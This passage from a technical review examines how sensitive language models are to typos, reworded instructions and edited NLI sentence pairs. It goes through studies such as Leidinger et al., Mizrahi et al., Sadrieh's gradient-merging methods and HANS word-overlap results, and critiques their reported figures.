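Liu and Chu also compared seven kinds of change. Four altered the wording or token order of the instruction template, and the other three altered one to three words or characters in the body of the prompt. In most cases typos moved the vector furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. This fits the tokenizer explanation, since a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces while a paraphrase with one or two new words leaves most pieces intact. The results for the template changes are unclear, because the main text reports that shifting token positions moved the vector further than swapping in synonyms, while the appendix reports the opposite for every model.

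### Whether scale or reasoning removes the problem

Romanou and colleagues argue that their results contradict the idea that this sensitivity disappears in larger models. Measured in points, the results give their argument some support, since the worst word-level change lowered the scores of both Qwen3 4B and GPT-5 by 9.3 points.

Within each model family, larger models lose a smaller share of their original accuracy to word-level changes. Llama 3.1 8B lost 22% and Llama 3.1 70B lost 11%, while Qwen3's loss fell from 12% at 4 billion weights to 9% at 32 billion. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 8% and GPT-5 lost 13%. Padding shows no steady trend with size, since Qwen3 8B lost more than twice as many points as Qwen3 4B. Training can matter more than size. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Flan-T5-large, with 0.8 billion weights, lost far less accuracy on the inference datasets than Vicuna, with 13 billion.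 They suggest that Flan-T5's extensive training on labelled tasks made the difference.

The evidence on reasoning comes from one model, Claude Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues ran it with and without step-by-step reasoning on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, adding typos and extra spaces and deleting function words.

| | Unchanged questions | Altered questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.0% | 89.2% | 2.8 points |
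| With reasoning | 93.0% | 90.6% | 2.4 points |

Reasoning reduced the fall by 0.4 points. The difference is statistically significant, but with accuracy already at 92% there was little room for improvement.

The accuracies are much higher than the 78.6% in the main table, and the drops are smaller. One reason is that this test excluded every question for which the scoring program could not extract an answer. Another is probably that it pooled all the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight. So some of the loss in the main table may come from wrongly formatted answers. These would still be a problem for anyone using the model, but a stricter answer format or a better extraction program might fix it.

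Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when changes to a question do not damage the reasoning. GPT-5 rated the reasoning on altered questions about two points lower out of 100 than on the originals, and correct answers tended to come with higher-rated reasoning. But GPT-5's prompt included the correct answer, so GPT-5 may have given lower ratings to reasoning that led to a different one.

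GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its 9.3-point loss does not show how it would perform with more reasoning. The tested version dates from August 2025, more than a year before the October 2026 edition of the paper. There is also no human score for comparison, since annotators checked a sample of the altered questions but did not answer them. People might also lose a few points on a text with typos in half its words.

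## Paraphrasing the instruction

Typos damage an instruction's spelling but leave its request alone. A paraphrase has no misspelt words, but it may ask for something slightly different.

### Which wordings ask the same question

The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" form a neutral pair, so the correct answer with the usual label words is "maybe". The table lists five instructions that look like paraphrases of one another, with the answer a literal-minded reader would give to each.

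| Instruction, placed after the premise | Literal answer |
|---|---|
| Is the claim "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" correct? | Maybe |
| Tell me if the claim "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is correct. | Maybe |
| Can you assume that some puppies are running to catch a stick? | No |
| Must some puppies be running to catch a stick? | No |
| Might some puppies be running to catch a stick? | Yes |

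Only the first two wordings suit a three-label dataset. "Can you assume" works well on RTE, which has one label for everything that does not follow. "Is the claim correct" has a weakness there, because a claim can be correct without following from the premise, as in the pair about Dana Reeve.

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as pieces of text with the same meaning but possibly different words and structure, and shows that whether two texts are paraphrases can depend heavily on context. "I am going" and "I go" usually count as paraphrases, but "I went to the party" and "I'll go to the party" do not. "We met at the club" means the same as "We met at the nightclub" only if the club was not a sports club. A practical test for a reworded instruction is whether the correct answer stays the same for every pair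 in the dataset. The last three wordings in the table fail this test on any three-label dataset with neutral pairs.

### Mood, tense, voice, modal verbs and synonyms

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) made the most detailed study of wording on NLI data, *The language of prompting*. They wrote 550 prompts by hand for three tasks, in parallel sets that differ in one grammatical feature at a time. For example, "Do you find this movie review positive?" becomes a statement, an order, a passive, a past or future question, or a question with "might" or "must". Other sets replace a noun with a synonym. One NLI prompt states that, given the premise, "you can assume that" the hypothesis holds, and another states that "the claim" is correct.

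Leidinger and colleagues tested five models with frozen weights and no solved examples in the prompt. These were OPT with 1.3 billion and 30 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned version of each (OPT-IML), and LLaMA with 30 billion parameters. OPT-IML's developers had kept all NLI datasets out of its training. Each prompt ended with the permitted answers, which were "yes" and "no" for RTE and also "maybe" for CB, and the most probable of these words counted as the model's answer. Leidinger and colleagues report using 500 examples per dataset, but CB has fewer than 500 labelled pairs, and its scores come in steps of 0.4 points, which suggests they used 250.

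The table gives the average accuracy of each kind of prompt for the two models with the clearest contrast.

| Kind of prompt | LLaMA 30B, RTE | LLaMA 30B, CB | OPT-IML 30B, RTE | OPT-IML 30B, CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 53.3 | 49.7 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| Question | 57.6 | 53.5 | 69.6 | 75.5 |
| Order | 57.7 | 52.4 | 70.2 | 80.1 |
| Active | 60.6 | 53.7 | 69.5 | 70.8 |
| Passive | 60.5 | 53.1 | 69.2 | 68.6 |
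| Past | 53.1 | 51.0 | 70.7 | 72.1 |
| Present | 53.0 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 74.2 |
| Future | 52.5 | 48.9 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| Modal verbs, worst to best | 57.3 to 62.8 | 49.6 to 53.4 | 70.6 to 72.2 | 70.5 to 74.9 |
| "claim" | 55.5 | 49.6 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| "assertion" | 57.1 | 52.0 | 74.3 | 78.2 |
| "entailment" | 55.4 | 42.4 | 70.2 | 75.2 |
| "implication" | 54.8 | 54.4 | 69.9 | 75.0 |
| No instruction | 45.0 | 55.2 | 41.2 | 79.2 |

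No grammatical form is best in every case. Prompts phrased as orders beat statements in all four columns, by half a point to more than four points. Voice hardly matters except on CB with OPT-IML, where active prompts lead by two points. The largest effect of changing a single word was on CB, where replacing "entailment" with "implication" raised LLaMA's score by 12 points. The same swap changed OPT-IML's score by 0.2 points.

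The "Question", "Active" and "Present" rows all cover active questions in the present tense, but each set contains different prompts. On RTE, LLaMA averages 57.6%, 60.6% and 53.0% on these sets. The 7.6-point gap between the highest and lowest is larger than most of the effects of mood, tense or voice in the table, so the choice of questions mattered at least as much as their grammar.

LLaMA's results on CB are a poor test of wording, because most of them are within a few points of the score from always giving the most common label. Leidinger and colleagues give chance on CB as 33.3%, which makes the results look better than they are. LLaMA averaged 55.2% with no instruction, and none of the 19 kinds of instruction, counting each modal verb separately, gave a higher average.

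OPT-IML scored 79.2% on CB without an instruction, and only instructions phrased as statements or orders did better on average, by less than a point. The instruction mattered on RTE, where both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing when they had none.

Leidinger and colleagues then looked for a property that would predict a good prompt. Gonen and colleagues had reported in 2022 that models do better with prompts of low perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model:

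perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it).

Fluent, ordinary text has low perplexity. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy and two properties of the prompts. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| | LLaMA 30B | OPT 1.3B | OPT-IML 1.3B | OPT 30B | OPT-IML 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, RTE | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.07 | −0.28* | 0.05 |
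| Perplexity, CB | 0.46* | 0.43* | 0.15* | −0.59* | −0.12 |
| Length, RTE | −0.47* | −0.46* | 0.13 | −0.08 | −0.31* |
| Length, CB | −0.38* | −0.40* | −0.27* | 0.03 | 0.43* |

Twelve of the 20 entries are significant, although Leidinger and colleagues summarize the results as no correlation. The signs differ between models. On CB, fluent prompts helped OPT 30B and hurt LLaMA, and longer prompts helped OPT-IML 30B and hurt the three models on the left, so a rule for writing prompts that holds for one model would mislead a user of another.

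They found no significant link with word frequency on either NLI dataset, but the test was weak because it used only four nouns. Their correlations for word frequency also match those for the number of meanings a word has to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

Neither larger models nor instruction training removed the variation. The gap on CB between the best and worst kinds of prompt was about 5 points for the smaller OPT-IML and about 12 for the larger one. Leidinger and colleagues also report that good prompts carry over poorly between datasets.

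### Rankings, worst cases and unfamiliar wordings

Three studies of the same period found large effects of wording on other tasks. The largest, *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), ran 20 models on 39 tasks, about 6.5 million test instances in all. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the instructions, which averaged more than 175 per task. An annotator discarded those that were wrong or incoherent, removing 10% of the rewordings for one benchmark and 16% for another. Without this check, many faulty rewordings would have counted as evidence of fragility.

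The models' rankings changed with the wording of the instruction. T0pp (called T0++ in earlier sections) ranked first on one task under one instruction and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46%. On 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, at least one pair of wordings produced mostly opposite rankings.

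These are extreme cases picked from the 19,900 possible pairs of 200 wordings. Each wording was tested on only 100 items, so the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is five percentage points. Chance alone would produce some striking reversals, but it does not explain all the differences between wordings, because Mizrahi and colleagues found statistically significant ones on 21 of the 25 tasks.

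Chance may also have widened the 45-point gap that Cao and colleagues reported between Llama-2-70B-chat's best and worst phrasings of each user request. The gap is between the highest and lowest of eleven GPT-4 ratings, and noisy ratings would differ even if the wording had no effect. The more useful finding is that bad wordings were hard to predict. In the Llama family, only 2% of requests had the same worst phrasing for every model, and across all seven models almost none did. Neither a phrasing's perplexity nor the model's internal activity identified the worst one in advance.

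Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested whether a model's familiarity with an instruction affects its accuracy. They collected 319 instructions for existing tasks from 36 graduate students in language technology and compared them with instructions from the models' training data. According to the text of the paper, the new wordings lowered accuracy by more than five points on average, but the average loss of the five models is 3.8 points in its main table, which weights four groups of tasks equally.

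The losses varied by task. On questions with four lettered options, most models lost less than a point, probably because the students' instructions resembled the training ones. On classification into several categories, Alpaca-7B fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. On seven datasets, Flan-T5 did better on average with an instruction for the wrong task that had appeared in its training than with a correct instruction that had not. This resembles Webson and Pavlick's results with misleading templates, and it suggests that some apparent understanding of instructions is recognition of their form. To reduce the losses, Sun and colleagues added a soft prompt and trained it so that equivalent instructions produced similar internal representations, which consistently improved accuracy on unfamiliar wordings.

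### When the instruction is vague

Some of this sensitivity may come from underspecified instructions. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of prompt. Minimal prompts, a style dating from the GPT-3 paper, contain no instruction, while instruction prompts state the task and list the permitted labels. They wrote or collected ten prompts of each kind for every dataset and ran them on five models, each with and without instruction training.

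On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 2% to 3% on average across the instruction prompts and by 20% to 30% across the minimal ones. The instruction prompts' average accuracy was only about three points higher, so clear instructions mainly prevented poor results.

This happens because, after a minimal prompt, a model may continue writing the film review it was given, so the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" are both tiny. Comparing them still produces an answer, but small changes in wording can reverse it. The label words' total probability correlated with accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.757.

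Clear instructions did not always help. On AG News, a dataset of news topics, every model did worse with them than with minimal prompts, and two of the models also did worse with them on the other text classification tasks. Adding two solved examples per label gave the most consistent improvement, especially in models trained to follow instructions. Pecher and colleagues conclude that vague prompts cause much but not all of the sensitivity.

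They tested no NLI dataset, and the argument applies only partly to Leidinger and colleagues, whose prompts contain a question and a list of permitted answers. These prompts don't explain when to answer "maybe", and a model that reads "Can you assume that ...?" literally has no reason to give that answer. The Russian prompt described earlier avoids this problem by defining all three of its digits. Some of the 12-point variation on CB could therefore come from vagueness about a single label, but CB has few neutral pairs, which limits how much of the variation this can explain.

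### When the scoring is too strict

The scoring method can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models twelve wordings of each instruction on six benchmarks. For multiple-choice questions, they first scored the open models with the common method of comparing the probabilities of the answer options. Then they let the models answer freely and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each response matched the correct answer.

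On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the first method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which must be a mistake, because twelve scores with that standard deviation can differ by at most about 2.4 points.) The judge also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent across wordings, raising the average rank correlation between pairs of wordings from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark with a carefully written scoring program, the wording had little effect under either method.

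For each benchmark, people checked 600 answers (50 questions under all twelve wordings), and their verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Only 73% of the questions had the same verdict under every wording, and on GPQA's graduate-level questions the figure was 52%. Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that wording has minimal impact, but it also means that about a quarter of the questions changed between right and wrong when the instruction changed.

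A judge model also works from a prompt, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies how sensitive judges are to its wording. One analysis classifies 50 judge prompts by six features, such as whether the prompt begins "Compare" or "Your task is to compare", and relates these features to how well judges agree. Hua and colleagues obtained nearly identical scores from a second judge model on ARC-Challenge, which is reassuring about the choice of judge but not about the wording of its prompt.

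Another remedy still compares probabilities but rewords the answers. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives each option the score of its most probable paraphrase, so that a correct answer is not rejected for unusual wording. This narrowed the gaps between English and Spanish scores even for open models with 70 billion or more parameters.

In NLI the permitted answers are usually one word each, which leaves less room for correct answers in an unexpected form. A free answer such as "The premise doesn't settle it" would still fail a strict match with "maybe". Leidinger and colleagues compare the probabilities of the label words, the kind of scoring that produced the large swings on ARC-Challenge. Nobody has rescored their prompts with a judge, so it is unknown how much of the variation they found would remain.

 

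### Newer models, and questions reworded instead of instructions

In 2026 multiple-choice tests by Romanou and colleagues, most models lost much less to paraphrases than to word-level changes such as typos. The worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points, while the worst word-level change lowered it by 6.5. The six open models lost at most 1.2 points to paraphrases and 7 to 9 to word-level changes. GPT-5 was the exception, losing 5.7 points to paraphrases and 9.3 to word-level changes.

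The comparison is slightly biased in favor of paraphrases over typos. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that a language model may turn a question into more standard English, which could make it easier to answer. They also reworded the questions, not the instruction, so a bad paraphrase could affect only one answer.

### Why no single wording is best

If some wordings were simply better than others, a researcher could find the best one on a small sample and use it everywhere. Sadrieh measured how far this is true, by comparing two gaps between the best and the worst wording:

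interaction share = 1 − (gap on the whole dataset / average gap on a single example).

The share is 100% when all the wordings are equally accurate but fail on different examples, like the two phrasings in the earlier four-item table. In that case, no choice of wording would help. The share is 0% when one wording is best and another is worst on every example, so choosing the best wording solves the problem.

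The 54% mentioned earlier is this share averaged over four models and eleven datasets. On ANLI the share was over 70%. Sadrieh describes it as a share of the variability between phrasings of the same example, but strictly it is a share of the gap between best and worst, not of the variance. The table gives the figures for the NLI datasets, with the three rounds of ANLI averaged.

| Dataset | Wordings | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B |
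|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 15 | 74% | 79% | 89% | 56% |
| RTE | 9 | 65% | 70% | 63% | 55% |
| CB | 15 | 36% | 31% | 52% | 15% |
| All eleven datasets | 5 to 15 | 57% | 53% | 66% | 41% |

Choosing a good wording helps more on CB than on ANLI. On CB with Qwen3 8B, some wordings did well on most examples and others did badly on most. On ANLI, the best wording for one pair was often poor for another.

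Guessing may explain part of the ANLI result. A model that guesses at random under each of 15 wordings will get almost every pair right at least once and wrong at least once, but its accuracy will be about the same under all of them, so its interaction share will be close to 100%. This explanation is consistent with ANLI being the hardest of these datasets by design and with the smallest model having the highest share. Some of the wordings also require different answer words, and Webson and Pavlick found that label words can matter more than the instruction.

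*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models can write variations of a prompt but cannot predict which ones will work best for each example.

### Training on many phrasings

A more direct approach is to train the model on many phrasings of each task. Sadrieh trained the four models in the table above this way on 48 datasets. The eleven test datasets, including all the NLI ones, contained only tasks absent from the training data. People wrote all the wordings.

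The gradient for each phrasing gives the direction to move every weight to make the correct answer more probable. Ordinary training averages these gradients. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients for at least two phrasings of the same examples had opposite signs on 57% of the weights, and averaging shrank the gradient by about 20%. The conflict was strongest in the first layers, where a model's activity depends most on the exact wording of the text.

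These figures are less dramatic than they sound. If five phrasings pushed each weight up or down at random, at least two would disagree on 94% of the weights. Five unrelated gradients of equal length would lose 55% of their length when averaged. The phrasings therefore agreed on a good deal, and the average similarity between their gradients was 0.54, where 1 means identical directions. Cancellation is also not obviously bad. Following the averaged gradient lowers the average error over all phrasings fastest, and some of what it cancels would help one phrasing at the expense of another. Testing the trained models is the only way to tell whether merging the gradients differently is an improvement.

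Sadrieh adapted two merging methods from work on combining separately trained models. The first, Prompt-TIES, has three steps:

1. For each phrasing, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's entries to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the entries that have the same sign as the total.

Suppose that three phrasings change one weight by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.5, all too large for the first step to remove. Ordinary averaging gives about +0.07, so the weight barely moves. Because the total, +0.2, is positive, Prompt-TIES discards the −0.5 and averages the other two, which gives +0.35. Prompt-DARE, the second method, differs only in the first step, where it removes 20% of the entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

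On the two small models, both methods roughly halved the variance between phrasings of the same example, counting only examples that the model got right under at least one phrasing. On Qwen3 0.6B, accuracy was also the highest of any method. On Llama 3.2 1B, consistency improved but accuracy fell somewhat.

The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion weights. To save computation, Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The phrasings conflicted about as much as before, but a method that treats each number separately may not suit these matrices, because many different sets of numbers in them can produce the same change to the model. The larger models also started with less than half as much variance between phrasings.

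Merging also left most of the gap between good and bad wordings. The interaction share was 50.5% with merging, only slightly below the 53.5% with ordinary training on shuffled phrasings. Across the training methods, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 34% of average performance for Llama 3.1 8B and 57% for Llama 3.2 1B.

Training a model to answer more consistently can make it consistently wrong. Sadrieh examined six examples from COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, on which ordinary training had given very mixed answers. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every wording, but one of those four answers was wrong.

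The simplest approach, which mixes all phrasings of all examples and shuffles them, was on average 1.4 to 4.1 points more accurate than training on a single phrasing. On three of the four models, it was also the most accurate of the three methods that differ only in how they arrange the phrasings during training. Training on one phrasing was risky, since switching between the first and third wording in each dataset's list changed Qwen3 8B's average accuracy by 8.4 points. The benefit of adding phrasings shrank as their number grew.

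Two established methods penalize the model during training when it treats equivalent phrasings differently. One penalizes differences in its answer probabilities, and the other differences in its internal representations. The first was the best method for Llama 3.1 8B, but for both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single phrasing. Sadrieh found that the consistency it produced on the training tasks did not carry over to new tasks.

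The scoring method affects these results too. Sadrieh mainly scored the overlap between the model's written answer and the correct one. When the score depended only on which of the permitted answers had the highest probability, the gap between the best and worst wordings shrank for every model, and most training methods tied on Qwen3 8B. Hua and colleagues found the reverse, with large differences between wordings under probability scoring and small ones for written answers. Differences in set-up probably explain this. Their judge accepted correct written answers in any phrasing, while overlap scoring penalizes a correct answer that is phrased differently. Their wordings also changed the option labels from letters to numbers, which directly affects the probabilities of the options.

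## Editing the sentences to be judged

Editing the premise or the hypothesis can change the correct answer, whereas rewording the instruction should not. In the Wither family example, the premise mentions a boy and the original hypothesis contradicts it. The edited hypothesis "The Wither's did not have sons" is still a contradiction, but "The Wither's had a boy" is an entailment.

A model could label both rewrites correctly by relying on word cues. McCoy and colleagues note that "not" often appears in contradictions in standard NLI training sets, so a model could answer "contradiction" whenever the word is present. "The Wither's had a boy" takes most of its words from the premise, and such overlap usually goes with entailment.

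### The hand-edited pairs

Ishibashi and colleagues had two annotators rewrite hypotheses from CB and MNLI in both ways. The label-changing edits turned entailments into contradictions or the reverse. There were 100 pairs in all. The published accuracies are consistent with 50 pairs from each dataset, with up to three rewrites missing from some sets. Each figure in the table is an average over either four AutoPrompt prompts or four models fine-tuned on the hand-written prompt.

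| Hypotheses | AutoPrompt, CB | AutoPrompt, MNLI | Hand-written, CB | Hand-written, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.5 | 40.5 | 95.5 | 71.0 |
| Reworded, same label | 55.5 | 43.2 | 93.0 | 66.7 |
| Edited, label reversed | 42.3 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 61.2 |

Rewording lowered the fine-tuned models' scores by 2.5 points on CB and 4.3 on MNLI, and slightly raised AutoPrompt's. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that AutoPrompt used the extra words in the longer hypotheses, but its gain on CB is about two more correct answers out of 200.

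The label-changing edits lowered scores far more, especially for the fine-tuned models on CB, which dropped from 95.5% to 41.8%, a loss of 53.7 points. Even so, these models switched to the new correct answer on at least 37% of the pairs. If they had kept all their original answers, the 95.5% that were right would have become wrong, and they would have scored at most 4.5%.

Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on "strongly perturbed training data", although they describe no alterations to the training data. A likelier explanation is that each CB hypothesis repeats a clause of its premise, so a model trained on 200 such pairs could label most new ones correctly from the premise alone and would then miss a change to the hypothesis. On MNLI, where the hypotheses are new sentences that a model has to read, the same method lost only 9.8 points.

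### Whether AutoPrompt is more robust

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that AutoPrompt withstands label-changing edits better. Its rate of degradation was 0.22 on CB and 0.03 on MNLI, compared with 0.56 and 0.14 for the hand-written prompt. This is another floor effect, because AutoPrompt was less accurate to begin with, so its accuracy had less room to fall. After the edits, the two methods were equally accurate on CB, and AutoPrompt was 22 points behind on MNLI.

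AutoPrompt's CB scores are close to what a prompt would get by ignoring the sentences. On the 51 CB validation pairs that are not neutral, a prompt that always answered "contradiction" would score 54.9%, and 45.1% after every label was reversed. AutoPrompt scored 54.5% before the reversal and 42.3% after it. This does not prove that its prompts always gave the same answer, but the test cannot rule it out.

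The starting score of 54.5% is doubtful too. The same four prompts averaged 68.3% on all 56 CB validation pairs, the set the edited pairs came from. If they scored 54.5% on 50 of those pairs, they could have averaged at most 59.4% on the full set, even with the other six correct. Either one of the figures is wrong, or the test used different prompts or pairs from those described.

Ishibashi and colleagues also write that this robustness explains AutoPrompt's "superior performance in various tasks". But in their experiments, the fine-tuned hand-written prompt beat AutoPrompt on both datasets at every training size.

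### Word overlap and other surface cues, 2019 to 2022

A surface cue is a feature that often accompanies a label in the training data but does not determine it. Models that rely on such cues do well on ordinary test pairs but fail when a small edit changes the label without removing the cue. HANS tests whether models rely on three such cues, each a special case of the one above it in the table. The examples are pairs that contain the cue but are not entailments, and the last column counts the MNLI training pairs for which the cue predicts the right or the wrong label.

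| Cue for entailment | Example where it fails | Right / wrong in MNLI training data |
|---|---|---|
| All the hypothesis's words occur in the premise | "The doctors visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 2,158 / 261 |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The senator near the lawyer danced", so "The lawyer danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", so "The actor slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

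Training on MNLI therefore does little to discourage a model from using these cues. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on it, including BERT. All four labeled nearly all the entailments in HANS correctly, but in most cases they were right on fewer than 10% of the other pairs. BERT was never right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

Prompts seemed a possible remedy, since a prompted model needs fewer training examples and so has less opportunity to pick up cues. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested this with RoBERTa-large in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, using 512 examples per label for the trained versions.

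| Method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with a prompt | 51.1 | 62.6 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 |
| Head-based fine-tuning | 81.4 | 52.6 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning with a penalty on changed weights | 82.7 | 60.2 |

Prompt-based fine-tuning did only 2.2 points better on HANS than head-based fine-tuning, and both did worse than the frozen model. The more examples the prompted model was trained on, the more it relied on word overlap. On the word-overlap part of HANS, its accuracy reached 100% on entailments and fell below 10% on non-entailments.

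Utama and colleagues point out that the frozen model did better on HANS than on MNLI, but random guessing would too. The model beat guessing by 12.6 points on HANS and 17.8 on MNLI. It was less biased towards entailment but not good at the task.

The penalty in the last row keeps each weight θ near its value before fine-tuning, θ*:

total error = α × (ordinary training error) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ (θ − θ*)²

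The sum runs over all the weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α balances the two parts. The penalty recovered 5.4 points on HANS but lost 1.6 on MNLI. Freezing the first 18 of the model's 24 layers recovered slightly more on HANS but lost 7.8 points on MNLI.

Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, found the same pattern with 16 training examples per label. After prompt-based fine-tuning on MNLI, RoBERTa-large correctly labelled 98.7% of the entailment pairs in HANS but 7.4% of the non-entailment pairs. For example, it labelled both "The president was advised by the doctor" and "The president advised the doctor" as entailing "The doctor advised the president". The gap was smaller after training on SNLI, at 91.3% against 31.7%.

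Kavumba and colleagues also looked for cues in the hypothesis alone by training RoBERTa without the premises. It reached 71.9% on SNLI, more than twice the score expected from guessing. They report 90.1% on MNLI, which is hard to believe because an earlier study they cite got 53.9%, and Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, got 90.55% from RoBERTa-large given both sentences. They may have left the premises in the input by mistake.

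The SNLI result is more credible. The prompted model was right on 82.2% of the SNLI pairs that could be solved from the hypothesis alone and on 67.1% of the others.

These results are for models from 2018 and 2019, and fine-tuning such a model in the usual way still produces them. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT trained on MNLI had 9.5% accuracy on the HANS non-entailments with full word overlap. Finding the shortcuts automatically and training the model to discount them raised accuracy to 54.3%, with large differences between runs.

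### Recent models on reworded pairs

Large models that follow instructions depend much less on word overlap. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave GPT-4o the sentences and an instruction, with no solved examples, and it scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. BERT, which they fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% and 52%.

A higher HANS score does not always mean better understanding, however. Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences, so the model answered "non-entailment" more often, which helps on HANS but hurts on MNLI.

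Aluguvelly tested meaning-preserving changes that imitate informal messages: slang ("homie" for "friend"), emoji in place of nouns and verbs, and filler such as "no cap" or "tbh" at the end of the hypothesis. The table gives accuracy for RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on each dataset, and for GPT-4o-mini, given only an instruction.

| Change | RoBERTa-large, SNLI | RoBERTa-large, MNLI | GPT-4o-mini, SNLI | GPT-4o-mini, MNLI |
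|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 90.6 | 87.9 | 82.6 |
| Slang | 92.8 | 90.1 | 87.3 | 82.6 |
| Emoji | 85.1 | 89.8 | 83.0 | 82.4 |
| Filler | 89.8 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 81.9 |
| All three | 82.1 | 88.0 | 81.6 | 81.5 |

GPT-4o-mini's score fell less than RoBERTa-large's in nearly every row, but emoji lowered both models' scores considerably on SNLI. Some of that drop may be legitimate, because one emoji can stand for "man", "boy" or "guy", and an SNLI label can depend on which word is meant. Filler cannot change the label, yet it misled the fine-tuned models. ELECTRA, a small fine-tuned model, changed its answer from entailment to contradiction when "deadass" followed the hypothesis "boys play football". Training on altered copies of the examples nearly removed the problem, raising RoBERTa-large's score on SNLI with all three changes from 82.1% to 92.8%.

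The newest model in these tests is GPT-5.2, which Mikami and Yanaka (2026), in *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, tried on 5,737 Japanese NLI pairs. The pairs contain particles meaning "only", "also" or "even". Many are variants of one another that differ only in their content words, such as names and verbs, and should all get the same label. Mikami and Yanaka measure how often two variants of a problem do get the same label:

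agreement = (pairs of variants with matching answers) / (all pairs of variants), averaged over problems.

GPT-5.2 scored 0.93 on agreement and 85.1% on accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to most problems, so it had nearly the same agreement, 0.92, but an accuracy of 52.2%.

### Recent models on edits that change the label

GPT-5.2's errors were concentrated in pairs that depend on presuppositions, which are the background assumptions of a sentence. For example, "Taro might have come too" presupposes that somebody else came. The "might" makes it uncertain whether Taro came, but not whether somebody else did. GPT-5.2 was right on 41.5% of the 1,057 pairs of this kind, which implies about 95% on all the others. Some of the errors could come from a stricter idea of what follows from a sentence than the annotators had, but Mikami and Yanaka read the reasoning of one smaller model and found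 plain mistakes, such as treating "might" as cancelling the presupposition.

Japanese also has pairs in which a single particle reverses the meaning. *Taro-shika ko-nakatta* means "Only Taro came" and *Taro-wa ko-nakatta* means "Taro did not come". The larger models generally labelled such pairs correctly and the smaller ones often failed. Mikami and Yanaka also compared the internal vectors of five open models. In all five, the "only Taro" sentence was closer to the sentence that contradicts it than to another sentence with the same meaning. The differences were small, from 0.003 to 0.028 on a scale where identical sentences score 1.

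Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, made both kinds of edit to logic problems. They used FOLIO, a dataset that resembles NLI with several premises and has the labels true, false and uncertain. A program changed one logical operator, for example by turning "or" into "and" or removing a "not". A theorem prover then worked out the new answer, and a language model translated the edited premise back into English. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for four of the seven open models. The last column gives the share of label-changing edits after which the model gave the answer to the original problem.

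| Model | Edits that keep the answer | Edits that change the answer | Old answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | 27.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | 42.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | 15.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | 23.2% |

The contrast resembles the one on CB in Ishibashi and colleagues' test, though the losses are smaller. Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that the models partly rely on patterns they associate with the original questions and answers. The accuracy figures fit that explanation, but the last column is weaker evidence for it. Thatikonda and colleagues count anything significantly above 10% as a sign of falling back on the old answer, but a model guessing among three labels would give the old answer a third of the time. Only Llama 3 8B gives it more than one third of the time.

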